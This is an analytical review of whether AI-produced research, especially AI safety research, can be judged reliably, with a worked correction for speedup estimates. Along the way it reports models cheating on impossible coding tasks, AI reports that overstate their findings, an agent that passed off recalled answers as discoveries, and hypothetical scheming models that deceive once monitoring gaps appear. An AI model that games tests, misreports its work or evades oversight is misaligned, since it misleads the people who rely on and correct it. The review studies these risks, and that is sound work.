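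The graders knew that AI had written the papers, which could have lowered the scores they gave. Each had also already answered the question in their own way. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That may be a fair complaint, but a reviewer who had never seen the original could not have made it. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They have published the reviews so that others can judge whether the criticisms are valid. To separate these biases from the papers' real faults, they would need similarly qualified reviewers who don't know which papers AI wrote.

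### A convincing medical report

Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for the natural sciences in *Real science is harder than benchmarks*. According to Kirgis and colleagues, specialised AI systems wrote full papers, and experts compared each one with a published study. These experts had not written the published studies, so they had less reason to favour a particular approach. However, an AI system might have found the published study online.

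*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) summarises what appears to be the same study as Ahmed's paper, and the two papers share a senior author. None of the five AI systems matched the originals in scope or depth. Their results varied from run to run, and the experts found invented content, large gaps in their coverage of the literature and overconfident conclusions. According to a Northeastern University news report, one task was to replicate a drug discovery study by Novartis.

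Gulluoglu and colleagues also describe a report that comes much closer to polished error. They asked Kosmos, an autonomous research system, to find out why some patients with inflammatory diseases don't respond to treatment. After about eight hours, it produced a well-illustrated, "seemingly convincing" report that claimed several major discoveries. Closer inspection showed that Kosmos had missed two highly relevant datasets, in a field where a dataset often covers only tens of patients. When testing its predictions, it had also treated two other datasets as independent, although they came from the same research group and were nearly identical.

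The second error matters more, because testing a prediction on nearly the same data can make it look far more reliable than it is. A careful reviewer could still miss the error, since the report describes a sensible test on separate data. The reviewer has to know the datasets or open them to catch it. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 only reviewed the literature and planned an analysis, and clearly said so. A reader judging by appearance would probably have preferred the Kosmos report, though Gulluoglu and colleagues did not collect ratings of either system's output.

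*The more you automate, the less you see*, an audit of AI research systems, looked for errors of this kind by building tasks with known limits. In one task, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, which limits how accurate an honest system can be. A score above that limit suggests that the system used the test data during training. In an ordinary paper, the same score would look like a good result.

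In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the auditor judged 53.7% of cases correctly with only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also had files from the research process. The researchers constructed these cases, so the percentages don't show how often real papers hide such flaws. But they suggest that giving reviewers the code and logs can help more than giving them extra time with the text.

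### Two papers that passed peer review

Two AI systems have got papers through ordinary peer review, where reviewers usually know less about the exact question than Africa and Nguyen did. The better documented is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes submitting three papers by the system's second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

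One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three AI papers had had that chance, the probability of at least one being accepted would have been 97%, and the expected number accepted would have been about two.

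Yamada and colleagues also chose which outputs to submit, keeping the most promising at each stage and checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. They did not edit the papers, and they argue that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with others and at greater cost. They are right, but the result describes the best papers a team could find, and an average paper from the system would probably have done worse. An independent evaluation of the system's first version, which Liu and colleagues summarise, found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven papers.

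The workshop reviewers may not have overrated the successful paper, which only had to meet a fairly low standard. The workshop invited interesting negative results, and the paper reported one. Yamada and colleagues, who had the code, also judged that one of their three papers was good enough for a workshop and that none was good enough for the main conference.

The second paper had to meet a higher standard. In May 2025, the company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted for the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper presented an automated way to get language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped reply to the reviewers. Their help may have removed the kind of errors and unclear writing that Africa and Nguyen disliked,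 so the acceptance doesn't show how Zochi's unaided work would have fared. The AI-assisted research may well have been sound.

### Chance and unreported attempts

A single acceptance is also partly luck. In the 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS experiments, paired committees disagreed on whether to accept a paper about a quarter of the time. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed 37.5% of the time, so their judgements were better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Yamada and colleagues add that in 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 17% of the time.

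A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes. The table shows the chance of at least one acceptance, assuming independent decisions. The middle column uses the 17% acceptance rate for papers that another committee rejected. That group includes good papers that narrowly missed acceptance, so the last column assumes a 5% chance for weaker work.

| Papers submitted | 17% chance each | 5% chance each |
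|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 4 | 53% | 19% |
| 10 | 84% | 40% |
| 20 | 98% | 64% |

A developer who submitted 20 weak papers would probably get at least one accepted, even if reviewers had no bias towards AI writing. Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue against using acceptances to measure AI research ability, since writing another paper now costs little and nobody has to report the failures. The objection doesn't apply to the workshop test, because Yamada and colleagues say they submitted only three papers, all to one venue. To judge whether it applies to Zochi's paper, a reader would need to know how many others Intology had submitted.

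Ordinary reviewers also have little time. Liu and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues add that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically and that some reviewers are inexperienced or work in another area. Such a reviewer would be unlikely to notice that two medical datasets are nearly identical.

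AI reviewers could reduce human reviewers' workload, but they may accept more weak papers. Yamada and colleagues built one that agreed with conference decisions about as well as a second human committee did, on a measure that weights accepted and rejected papers equally. But it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected, while the second committee, at NeurIPS, accepted 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. The AI reviewer was also much less likely than the second committee to reject papers that had been accepted.

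### False proofs that looked right

The value of checking is clearer in mathematics, because an expert who works through a proof can usually tell whether it is right. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five unsolved problems in their own field, combinatorial optimisation. They chose problems they thought a strong student could solve within a day, supplied one or two related papers for each, and did not reveal the answers they expected.

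GPT-5 gave nearly correct proofs for three problems, and its result for one of them disproved what Feldman and Karbasi had expected. Its attempts at the other two failed, although both looked convincing at first. The reviewers were specialists who had designed the problems and were looking for errors, yet they found the deep flaws only by examining the proofs in detail.

Expertise may even have made one of the false proofs more convincing. On the fifth problem, GPT-5 proposed the same algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind, but its analysis was wrong. They then realised that the problem was harder than they had thought and that the algorithm might not work. A reviewer who already believes in an approach has less reason to doubt a proof that uses it. The graders' own preferences could have hurt the AI papers in the shadow evaluations, but they could have helped a different paper.

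The checking also took far longer than the writing. GPT-5 spent under three minutes on its proof for the first problem. The proof was mostly right, but Feldman and Karbasi had to work out that one inequality holds only under a condition that GPT-5 had neither stated nor checked. They say they tested only five problems and one model because verification was so laborious. A reviewer with an hour would have had to judge at least part of the work on a first impression.

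Feldman and Karbasi did not score the proofs before and after checking them, and two false proofs are too few to estimate how often specialists misjudge a proof on first reading. But their account shows that specialists can be misled by the text and then correct themselves if they have time and a clear standard of correctness.

Newer models prove much more than GPT-5. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on open conjectures about sequences of integers, written in a formal language. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43–44% of a random sample. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so fluent writing can't help a false one pass. But software translated these conjectures into the formal language, and a correct proof of a bad translation would leave the original conjecture open. Someone who understands the mathematics still has to compare the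 translation with the original.

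## Why interpretability and conceptual safety research are most exposed

Feldman and Karbasi could find the flaws in GPT-5's false proofs because mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid. Safety researchers often have no such standard. Interpretability researchers can run experiments, but they may report only the examples that support their claim. In conceptual research, reviewers have only the argument to judge because there is no experiment to run.

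### Three ways to check research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clear measurement, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but another experiment or a formal proof can settle many disagreements. Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle.

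Alignment research includes all three kinds. The table places five tasks on this scale, mostly using Carlsmith's own examples.

| Safety task | Kind of research | What could expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model flatter its users less often | Number go up | Measuring again with new prompts |
| Explain what a circuit in a model computes | Normal science | Altering the circuit and watching the model's behaviour |
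| Test whether people judge answers better after two AI systems debate them | Normal science | Questions with known answers |
| Propose such debates as a way to supervise AI, as researchers did in 2018 | Conceptual at the time | Counterarguments |
| Argue from all the evidence that a new model is safe to release | Largely conceptual | Counterarguments, or harm after release |

Debate appears twice because a topic can change category. In 2018 researchers could only argue about whether debate would work, but models later became good enough to test it in experiments.

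A single project can also mix the categories. A model's flattery score may fall because the model flatters less or because it has learned to recognise the test, and somebody has to judge which is more likely. Carlsmith thinks a safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe, always needs some conceptual work because researchers have to combine very different experiments into one estimate of risk.

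He worries that people may be unable to tell when AI has done conceptual research well, but he doesn't claim that AI will be bad at it. In 2025 he already considered the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he points out that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments.

### From flawed judgement to false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. In their scenario, the developer uses each generation of AI to help study the next. It then uses this research in an overall safety assessment to estimate the probability that the new model is not scheming. Their argument has five main premises.

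1. The assessment depends on tasks that people judge badly in systematic ways. Researchers must decide how much honesty tests and other stand-ins reveal about a model's behaviour after release, and how to combine many uncertain results.
2. AI systems that learn from this flawed judgement will make errors that reviewers miss.
3. Reviewers will find these errors harder to spot than the errors in human research.
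4. Errors in different papers will tend to occur together, so a large body of research can look stronger than it is.
5. The developer can't safely discover the mistake by releasing the model and seeing what happens.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science in support of the first premise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. This shows that a whole field can misjudge a question for decades. The premise is a plausible extension of that evidence, which doesn't establish how often alignment researchers misjudge papers.

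The evidence supports only half of the second premise. Current AI systems do make errors in research-like work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues also cite GPT-5's false proofs and the overselling that Greenblatt described. They also grant that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. But people caught all of the errors cited, so these examples can't show how many others went unnoticed.

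The paper gives five reasons for the third premise, and the support for them is uneven.

| Reason | How it could hide errors | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Experiments with people, on small models and short tasks |
| Alien mistakes | AI errs in ways that reviewers don't think to check | A hypothetical example |
| Correlated research | Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake | Shared weights and training data; effect on review unmeasured |
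| Research volume | Reviewers have less time, and more papers to relate to each other | AI users post more preprints; effect on error detection unmeasured |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | Reviewers can't follow the steps | Conjecture about future systems |

AI agents can make alien mistakes, which a human researcher would be unlikely to make and a reviewer might therefore not look for. For example, an agent might build a test for scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

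Human safety research also contains undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that AI research could contain more after review, though they cite no direct measurement of the difference. In some cases AI may do better, as when the agent built by Haklay and colleagues questioned the published "previous-token head" label. Hidden errors in AI work are therefore a reason to prefer human work only if reviewers miss more errors in AI work than in human work on the same kind of task.

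### Ten papers with one assumption

To illustrate the fourth premise, Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI has written ten papers, each giving evidence that the AI's successor is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions can be wrong, even if each paper reports its experiment correctly.

In a hypothetical example, a team starts with a 50% probability that the new model is scheming, and then reads ten papers that each report a test the model passed. If the theory is right, an honest model passes each test 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time, so each pass divides the odds of scheming by three. If the team treats the ten results as independent, it divides the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.002%.

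Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong and that, if it is, a scheming model would pass each test as easily as an honest one.

*P(ten passes if scheming) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035*

*P(ten passes if honest) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349*

*P(scheming after ten passes) = 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.349) ≈ 9%*

The true risk is therefore more than 5,000 times what the team believes. The first three papers lower the risk from 50% to 12%, the other seven lower it only to 9%, and a hundred more of the same kind would barely change it.

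The arithmetic is certain given its premises, but nobody knows how strongly real alignment papers depend on shared assumptions. A careful team would notice an assumption that all ten papers stated openly. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about dependencies that no one has identified, such as a habit that every copy of the AI learned in training. The team could base its assessment on a few key papers, but then it would have to trust whoever chose them, and that might be the AI.

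Under the fifth premise, alignment might not recover from such errors the way physics recovered from the aether. Physicists could keep testing, but a developer that wrongly trusts a scheming model may not get another chance. The premise applies to future systems that can do irreversible harm. According to the paper, misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Researchers can still learn from mistakes with these models.

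AI help could also fail in ways that don't involve persuasive errors. Even without deliberate sabotage, people and AI together might find no solution, a possibility that Bowkis and colleagues set aside. Carlsmith adds shortages of time, data, money and practical effort, and considers these extremely serious. Better reviewing wouldn't solve those problems. But persuasive errors are harder to notice than the lack of a solution, because a team with ten convincing papers may think it has succeeded.

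### A neuron with three meanings

Carlsmith treats interpretability as empirical work and is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it. Experiments can refute an explanation of a neuron, as they did with the explanation "days of the week", but a reviewer may see only the examples that activated the neuron most strongly.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading such examples can be. The researchers ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. These included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reasonable explanation would be that the neuron detects song titles. They then repeated the search with other texts.

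| Source of sentences | Strongest examples | Natural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | What various songs mean | Song titles |
| Wikipedia passages | "On 15 September 1940…" and similar openings | Dated events |
| Novels | Characters taking a document, a card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket | People taking things out |

A reviewer who saw only the Quora sentences would have had no reason to doubt the song-title explanation. The ten strongest examples made up about 0.006% of the Quora questions, so they gave very little evidence of how the neuron responded to the rest.

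The examples looked alike partly because BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways. When one sentence strongly activates a neuron, similar sentences often do too, so the ten that activate it most can share a topic even if the neuron doesn't track that topic. Each collection of texts also covers a narrow range of language, so searching a different collection turns up a different group of similar sentences.

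Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how readily people see such patterns. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of the strongest examples for single neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random selections, so the patterns in the strongest examples were mostly real features of the sentences. However, both also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of the strongest examples for random combinations of neurons, which no one had particular reason to expect to be meaningful. Each neuron examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four collections of text.

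The study covered a few dozen cases in one old model and doesn't show that every explanation of a neuron is an illusion. Some neurons did track particular words in all four collections. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, but only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing explanations on several datasets. This takes little effort and would have immediately exposed the flaw in the song-title explanation. But a reviewer can't rely on this test if the AI that wrote the report also chose the data.

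### Good scores for random networks

Many researchers now explain "features" instead of single neurons. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of parts, and they hope each part has one clear meaning. There are too many features for people to study, so a language model usually writes the explanations and an automatic test scores them.

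In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high interpretability score shows that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used them to judge which words in a text the researchers had correctly marked as activating each feature.

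In many settings, explanations for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models, though the difference was larger for the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the input words with random noise, so the test did measure something.

These explanations could still be accurate, because features in the random copies usually responded to one word or a few, and an explanation could simply name those words. But a high score doesn't show that an explanation reveals what the model learned in training. An expert might catch this by noticing that features in the random copies stayed simple in later layers, while those in the trained models became more complex. The study used automatic scores, so it can't show whether experts would have noticed.

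*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of four standard designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers might have taken as a success if they had not known the true features.

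The team also trained autoencoders on a real model while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test that edits features to see whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. So even evidence from an intervention on the model may not prove that the features are the right ones. But the other parts of these autoencoders trained normally, and in one version the random directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees. The results show that the usual scores aren't enough to establish that features are meaningful, but they don't show that the features are meaningless.

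### AI agents that explain models

An AI agent can run its own experiments, so it could catch many of these errors before a reviewer sees the report, but in 2026 agents did this unreliably. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 31 small networks to explain. Claude Code altered the network to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed from sample inputs and outputs without loading the network.

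Claude Code and another agent that had to follow a fixed cycle of observing, guessing and testing each identified the networks' overall tasks correctly about 77% of the time. A correct description therefore didn't show that the agent had tested it. Khan and colleagues found that the fixed cycle did help with the harder job of describing individual components.

Their results also show that fitting the evidence is much easier than being right. For a sample of 17 components, two people rated how well the agents' hypotheses followed from their observations, and the three strongest models averaged 1.94 out of 2. On the full benchmark, these models' final descriptions of components scored only between 0.46 and 0.59 out of 1. The two scales measure different things and the descriptions were marked strictly, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But Khan and colleagues trace most failures to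 the testing stage. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tests were weaker.

Matching a published answer isn't strong evidence either. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations with human analyses of six circuits, and the agent looked competitive. But when they asked the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, about one of the circuits, it listed the components and their jobs from memory. It hadn't mentioned recognising the circuit during the analysis, and most of its explanations were worded differently from the original paper, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for independent discoveries.

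The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with randomly shuffled data to see how far it relied on them. Its explanations got much worse only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but it may also have relied on memory when the evidence was poor.

The same team tried a check that needs no expert opinion. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the experts' groupings of components were better than the agent's average groupings on all five tasks, although the agent's best attempt sometimes beat the experts. Both did better than random groupings. This is some evidence that published human explanations, despite their faults, were more reliable than a typical run of the agent.

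Technical evidence in an AI's report may also add less than it appears to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that current tools for examining a model's internals do not clearly help interpretability agents. A report full of measurements of a model's internals could impress reviewers more than a plain study of the model's behaviour without being any more accurate.

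In these studies, agents produce plausible wrong explanations and sometimes fail to test them. The studies don't show how often specialists without an answer key would accept such explanations. Researchers could measure this by planting errors.

### One false premise in a fluent argument

In conceptual research there may be no second dataset to try. Suppose an AI system writes the following summary of a safety case.

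> Model B is only slightly more capable than Model A, and small gains in capability bring small changes in behaviour. Model A behaved honestly in 10,000 varied tests, including tests for deception and sabotage. Any dishonesty in Model B should therefore be rare and mild, and existing monitoring would catch it. Some uncertainty remains, so we recommend releasing Model B in stages.

The second sentence is false as a general rule. Imagine two models that each deceive people only when they put the chance of the developer catching them below 50%. Model A puts the chance at 52%. Model B is slightly better at finding gaps in the monitoring and puts it at 48%. The two models have almost the same abilities, but Model A passes all 10,000 tests and Model B is ready to deceive its users.

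A reviewer could miss the false sentence for several reasons. It sounds like common sense and is true of most small upgrades. The sentences around it contain facts the reviewer can check, and confirming that Model A passed its tests feels like progress even though the conclusion depends on something else. The reasoning after the false sentence follows smoothly. The last sentence sounds cautious, but it addresses how to release the model, not the weak premise.

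Even a reviewer who doubted the second sentence might give the passage a good score. If they gave that sentence 3 out of 10 and the other four 9 each, the average would be 7.8. But the case for releasing Model B fails without the second sentence, so an average is the wrong way to judge the passage.

Testing Model B directly might not settle the matter, because if it can recognise a test, it may behave well until after its release. The reviewer therefore has to think of the counterexample. An alignment specialist may well think of this one, because the field has long worried about models that behave well only under observation. Carlsmith himself warns that scheming models could distort the evidence from behavioural tests. But an unfamiliar argument might depend on an assumption that no one has examined yet.

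The reviewer could also ask other AI systems to split the argument into separate claims and attack each one. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps if the separate claims are easier to judge than the whole. Here it would draw attention to the second sentence, and if an AI critic found the counterexample, the reviewer could confirm it within minutes. But if the critic found nothing, the reviewer still wouldn't know whether the argument was sound or the critic was weak.

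### Help from markets and from checkable fields

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies need good evaluation too. They want AI to design products, plan business strategies and look for cancer treatments, and poor evaluation would hold back all of this. They will therefore spend heavily on the problem, and some of their solutions may carry over to alignment.

But he also warns that mistakes in those fields may do less damage, so companies could settle for methods that aren't reliable enough for alignment. He adds that the improvements may arrive only after AI has greatly accelerated capability research. A company can discover that a convincing business strategy was wrong when it eventually loses money, but customers who never learn whether a conceptual argument was correct can reward an AI only for persuading them. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to improve interpretability,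 where experiments can expose errors, than arguments about the behaviour of future systems.

Models already write well, but this is weak evidence that training them on a growing range of checkable tasks will also make them good at hard-to-check tasks on which human judgement is flawed. Some people expect skills to carry over in this way. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are good at judging writing, so developers could train for it directly.

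If an AI had a strong record in fields where its work can be checked, that would be evidence of competence. People trust a doctor or an engineer partly because others could verify their earlier work. How far a record applies to new work depends on how similar the new work is. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. Success would show that the AI understands the existing tests, but if those tests don't measure honesty, it might have learned nothing about honesty.

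Skill doesn't always carry over, even between similar tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best descriptions of artificial networks, but its descriptions of the Llama circuit were mostly wrong. Khan and colleagues found that it often mistook signals that merely accompanied the right answer for causes of it. This is only one case, and Claude's skill did carry over, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

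Researchers can measure how well competence transfers by using problems that are hard for the judges but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that a specialist can check and a non-specialist can't, and finished research that the AI hasn't seen. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents unpublished questions, which were close to the second kind. The agents were skilled at engineering, where a crash or an error message reveals many mistakes, but that skill did not carry over to designing experiments or drawing conclusions.

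## How overrated work inflates a speedup estimate, and how to correct it

A team that can't check which of its outputs are right can still estimate its speedup from AI by dividing the number of outputs reviewers accept with AI by the number they accept in a period without it. This estimate can be badly wrong when reviewers accept wrong work, and the team can correct it only if it knows how often they do.

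### An invented team

The team and all the figures in this example are invented. The team works the same number of hours each year, and every correct output is worth the same.

Without AI, the team produces 10 outputs a year, of which 5 are correct. With AI it produces 30, of which 9 are correct, so the true speedup is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. Reviewers accept 90% of correct outputs, with or without AI. They accept 20% of wrong outputs produced without AI and 40% of those produced with it, because the AI-assisted ones are more persuasive. The table shows the average results.

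| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10 | 30 |
| Right and accepted | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Wrong and accepted | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| All accepted | 5.5 | 16.5 |

Accepted outputs rise from 5.5 to 16.5, an apparent speedup of 3.0. Reviewers accept 55% of the work in both years, so the acceptance rate doesn't show that more of the accepted work is wrong. The share that is wrong is 51% for accepted AI-assisted work, compared with 18% for accepted unassisted work.

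The estimate would stay high even if AI had made the team less productive. If only 4 of the 30 AI-assisted outputs were right, the true speedup would be 0.8, but reviewers would accept 14 outputs and the apparent speedup would be 2.5. If none were right, reviewers would still accept 12, for an apparent speedup of 2.2.

### What the inflation depends on

The size of the error depends on how many outputs reviewers accept for each one that is right:

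*apparent speedup = true speedup × (accepted per right output with AI ÷ accepted per right output without AI)*

In the example, reviewers accept 1.83 outputs for every right one with AI and 1.1 without it, so a true speedup of 1.8 appears to be 3.0 (1.8 × 1.83 ÷ 1.1). The number accepted per right output grows when reviewers are easier to fool or have more wrong work to judge. The next table shows the effect of changing one or both of these factors.

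| Situation | Accepted without AI | Accepted with AI | True speedup | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.5 | 16.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 40% false acceptance in both groups | 6.5 | 16.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 40% in both groups; 9 of 18 AI-assisted outputs right | 6.5 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% in both groups; 12 of 15 AI-assisted outputs right | 6.5 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers accept 70% of right and 5% of wrong AI-assisted outputs | 5.5 | 7.35 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

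In the second row, reviewers accept wrong outputs at the same rate whether the work is human or AI-assisted, yet the estimate is still 2.5. The AI-assisted group contains 21 wrong outputs and the human group only 5, so reviewers accept many more wrong outputs from the AI-assisted group. Even if a study showed that experts had no bias towards AI writing, the speedup estimate could therefore still be too high.

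The bias cancels when both groups have the same acceptance rates and the same share of correct work, as in the third row. If AI makes the team's work more reliable, as in the fourth row, the estimate is too low because false acceptances inflate the human baseline more than the AI-assisted result.

The last row describes reviewers who distrust AI work. They accept very few wrong outputs, but they also reject 30% of the correct AI-assisted ones, which makes a useful tool look barely useful. Some AI reviewers are about this strict. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 language models judged whether the code for parts of computer chips met its specification. They rejected 24% of the correct designs and accepted only 4% of the wrong ones.

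### Safety research next to capability research

Suppose a capability team has the same outputs as the invented safety team, with 5 of 10 right without AI and 9 of 30 right with it. Its reviewers can run benchmarks, so they accept only 5% of wrong outputs, whether or not AI was used. AI raises the number of accepted outputs from 4.75 to 9.15, an apparent speedup of 1.9.

Both teams gained equally, but a manager who compared them would see a speedup of 3.0 for safety and 1.9 for capabilities, and might conclude that safety research was pulling ahead. The manager could make the same mistake even if the safety team were falling behind. If only 6 of its 30 AI-assisted outputs were right, its true speedup would be 1.2 but would appear to be 2.7.

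Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that AI companies track whether automation helps safety research as much as capability research. They also warn that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, in which case capabilities could advance faster than the safeguards they need. If companies measure the safety speedup through acceptances, the difficulty of measuring safety would also make that speedup look larger than it is.

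The 5% rate for capability research is an assumption, and the rate would be higher for a team whose models had already seen the benchmark questions. Reviewers who distrusted AI safety work could also reverse the error. With the rates in the last row of the table, safety would appear to gain 1.3 and capabilities 1.9, and a company might give its safety team less AI help than the team could use.

### Working back from acceptances to right answers

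A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct the estimate. The accepted outputs are a mixture of right outputs, accepted at the true acceptance rate, and wrong ones, accepted at the false acceptance rate. Solving for the share of outputs that are right gives:

*share right = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)*

The share of AI-assisted outputs that are right is (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40), or 30%. For the unassisted outputs it is (0.55 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 50%. So 9 of the 30 assisted outputs and 5 of the 10 unassisted ones are right, and the speedup is again 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8.

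Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers. They show that the raw acceptance rate overstates the share of right work when that share is low and understates it when it is high. With the example's rates for AI-assisted work, the acceptance rate matches the true share when 80% of outputs are right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes a judge who does better than random guessing. If reviewers accepted right and wrong work equally often, the formula would divide by zero.

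The correction is only as accurate as the rates that go into it. The next table shows what happens to the corrected estimate if the team misestimates only the false acceptance rate for AI-assisted work.

| Assumed false acceptance rate | Estimated share right | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 42% | 2.5 |
| 40% (the true rate) | 30% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

If the team measures the 40% rate by giving reviewers 100 wrong outputs, chance alone could easily put its answer ten percentage points off, at about 30% or 50%. The corrected speedup could then be anywhere from 0.75 to 2.5, so the team couldn't tell whether AI had helped. With 400 wrong outputs, the speedup range narrows to about 1.3 to 2.2. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing such test cases unevenly between right and wrong outputs to get the most precise result. Their variance formula puts the best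 share of wrong outputs at about four fifths of the AI-assisted test cases here.

The team's own output also adds noise. Even if the team knows every rate exactly, in a typical year its reviewers will accept two or three more or fewer AI-assisted outputs than expected. Dividing by 0.5 doubles that error to about five right outputs, when the true number is only nine. A useful estimate therefore has to pool the work of many teams.

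### Why each group needs its own rates

To save money, the team might measure its reviewers' error rates once and use them for both groups. In the example, the correction would then leave the speedup at 3.0. Reviewers accept 55% of each group, so any shared pair of error rates gives both groups the same share of right work.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison worse than no correction. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology exam questions with known answers, and an AI judge, Mistral Large, marked them. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The uncertainty range for that corrected difference lay entirely below zero, so a reader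 would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

Using separate rates removed most of this bias but left an estimate too imprecise to use, ranging from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's true and false acceptance rates differed by only about 0.09, and dividing by that gap magnified every small error about eleven times. Fiedler recommends reporting this gap for each group before trusting any corrected comparison. In the invented example, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.7. Both are large enough to use, but the difference between them is a reason not to share rates.

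The false acceptance rate also goes out of date. Training tends to remove the obvious errors first, so the rate for last year's model may be much too low for this year's.

Lee and colleagues assume that people can supply the true answers to check the AI judge against. For hard-to-check safety research, the human judges' own accuracy is in question, so the team has to get the true answers from somewhere else.

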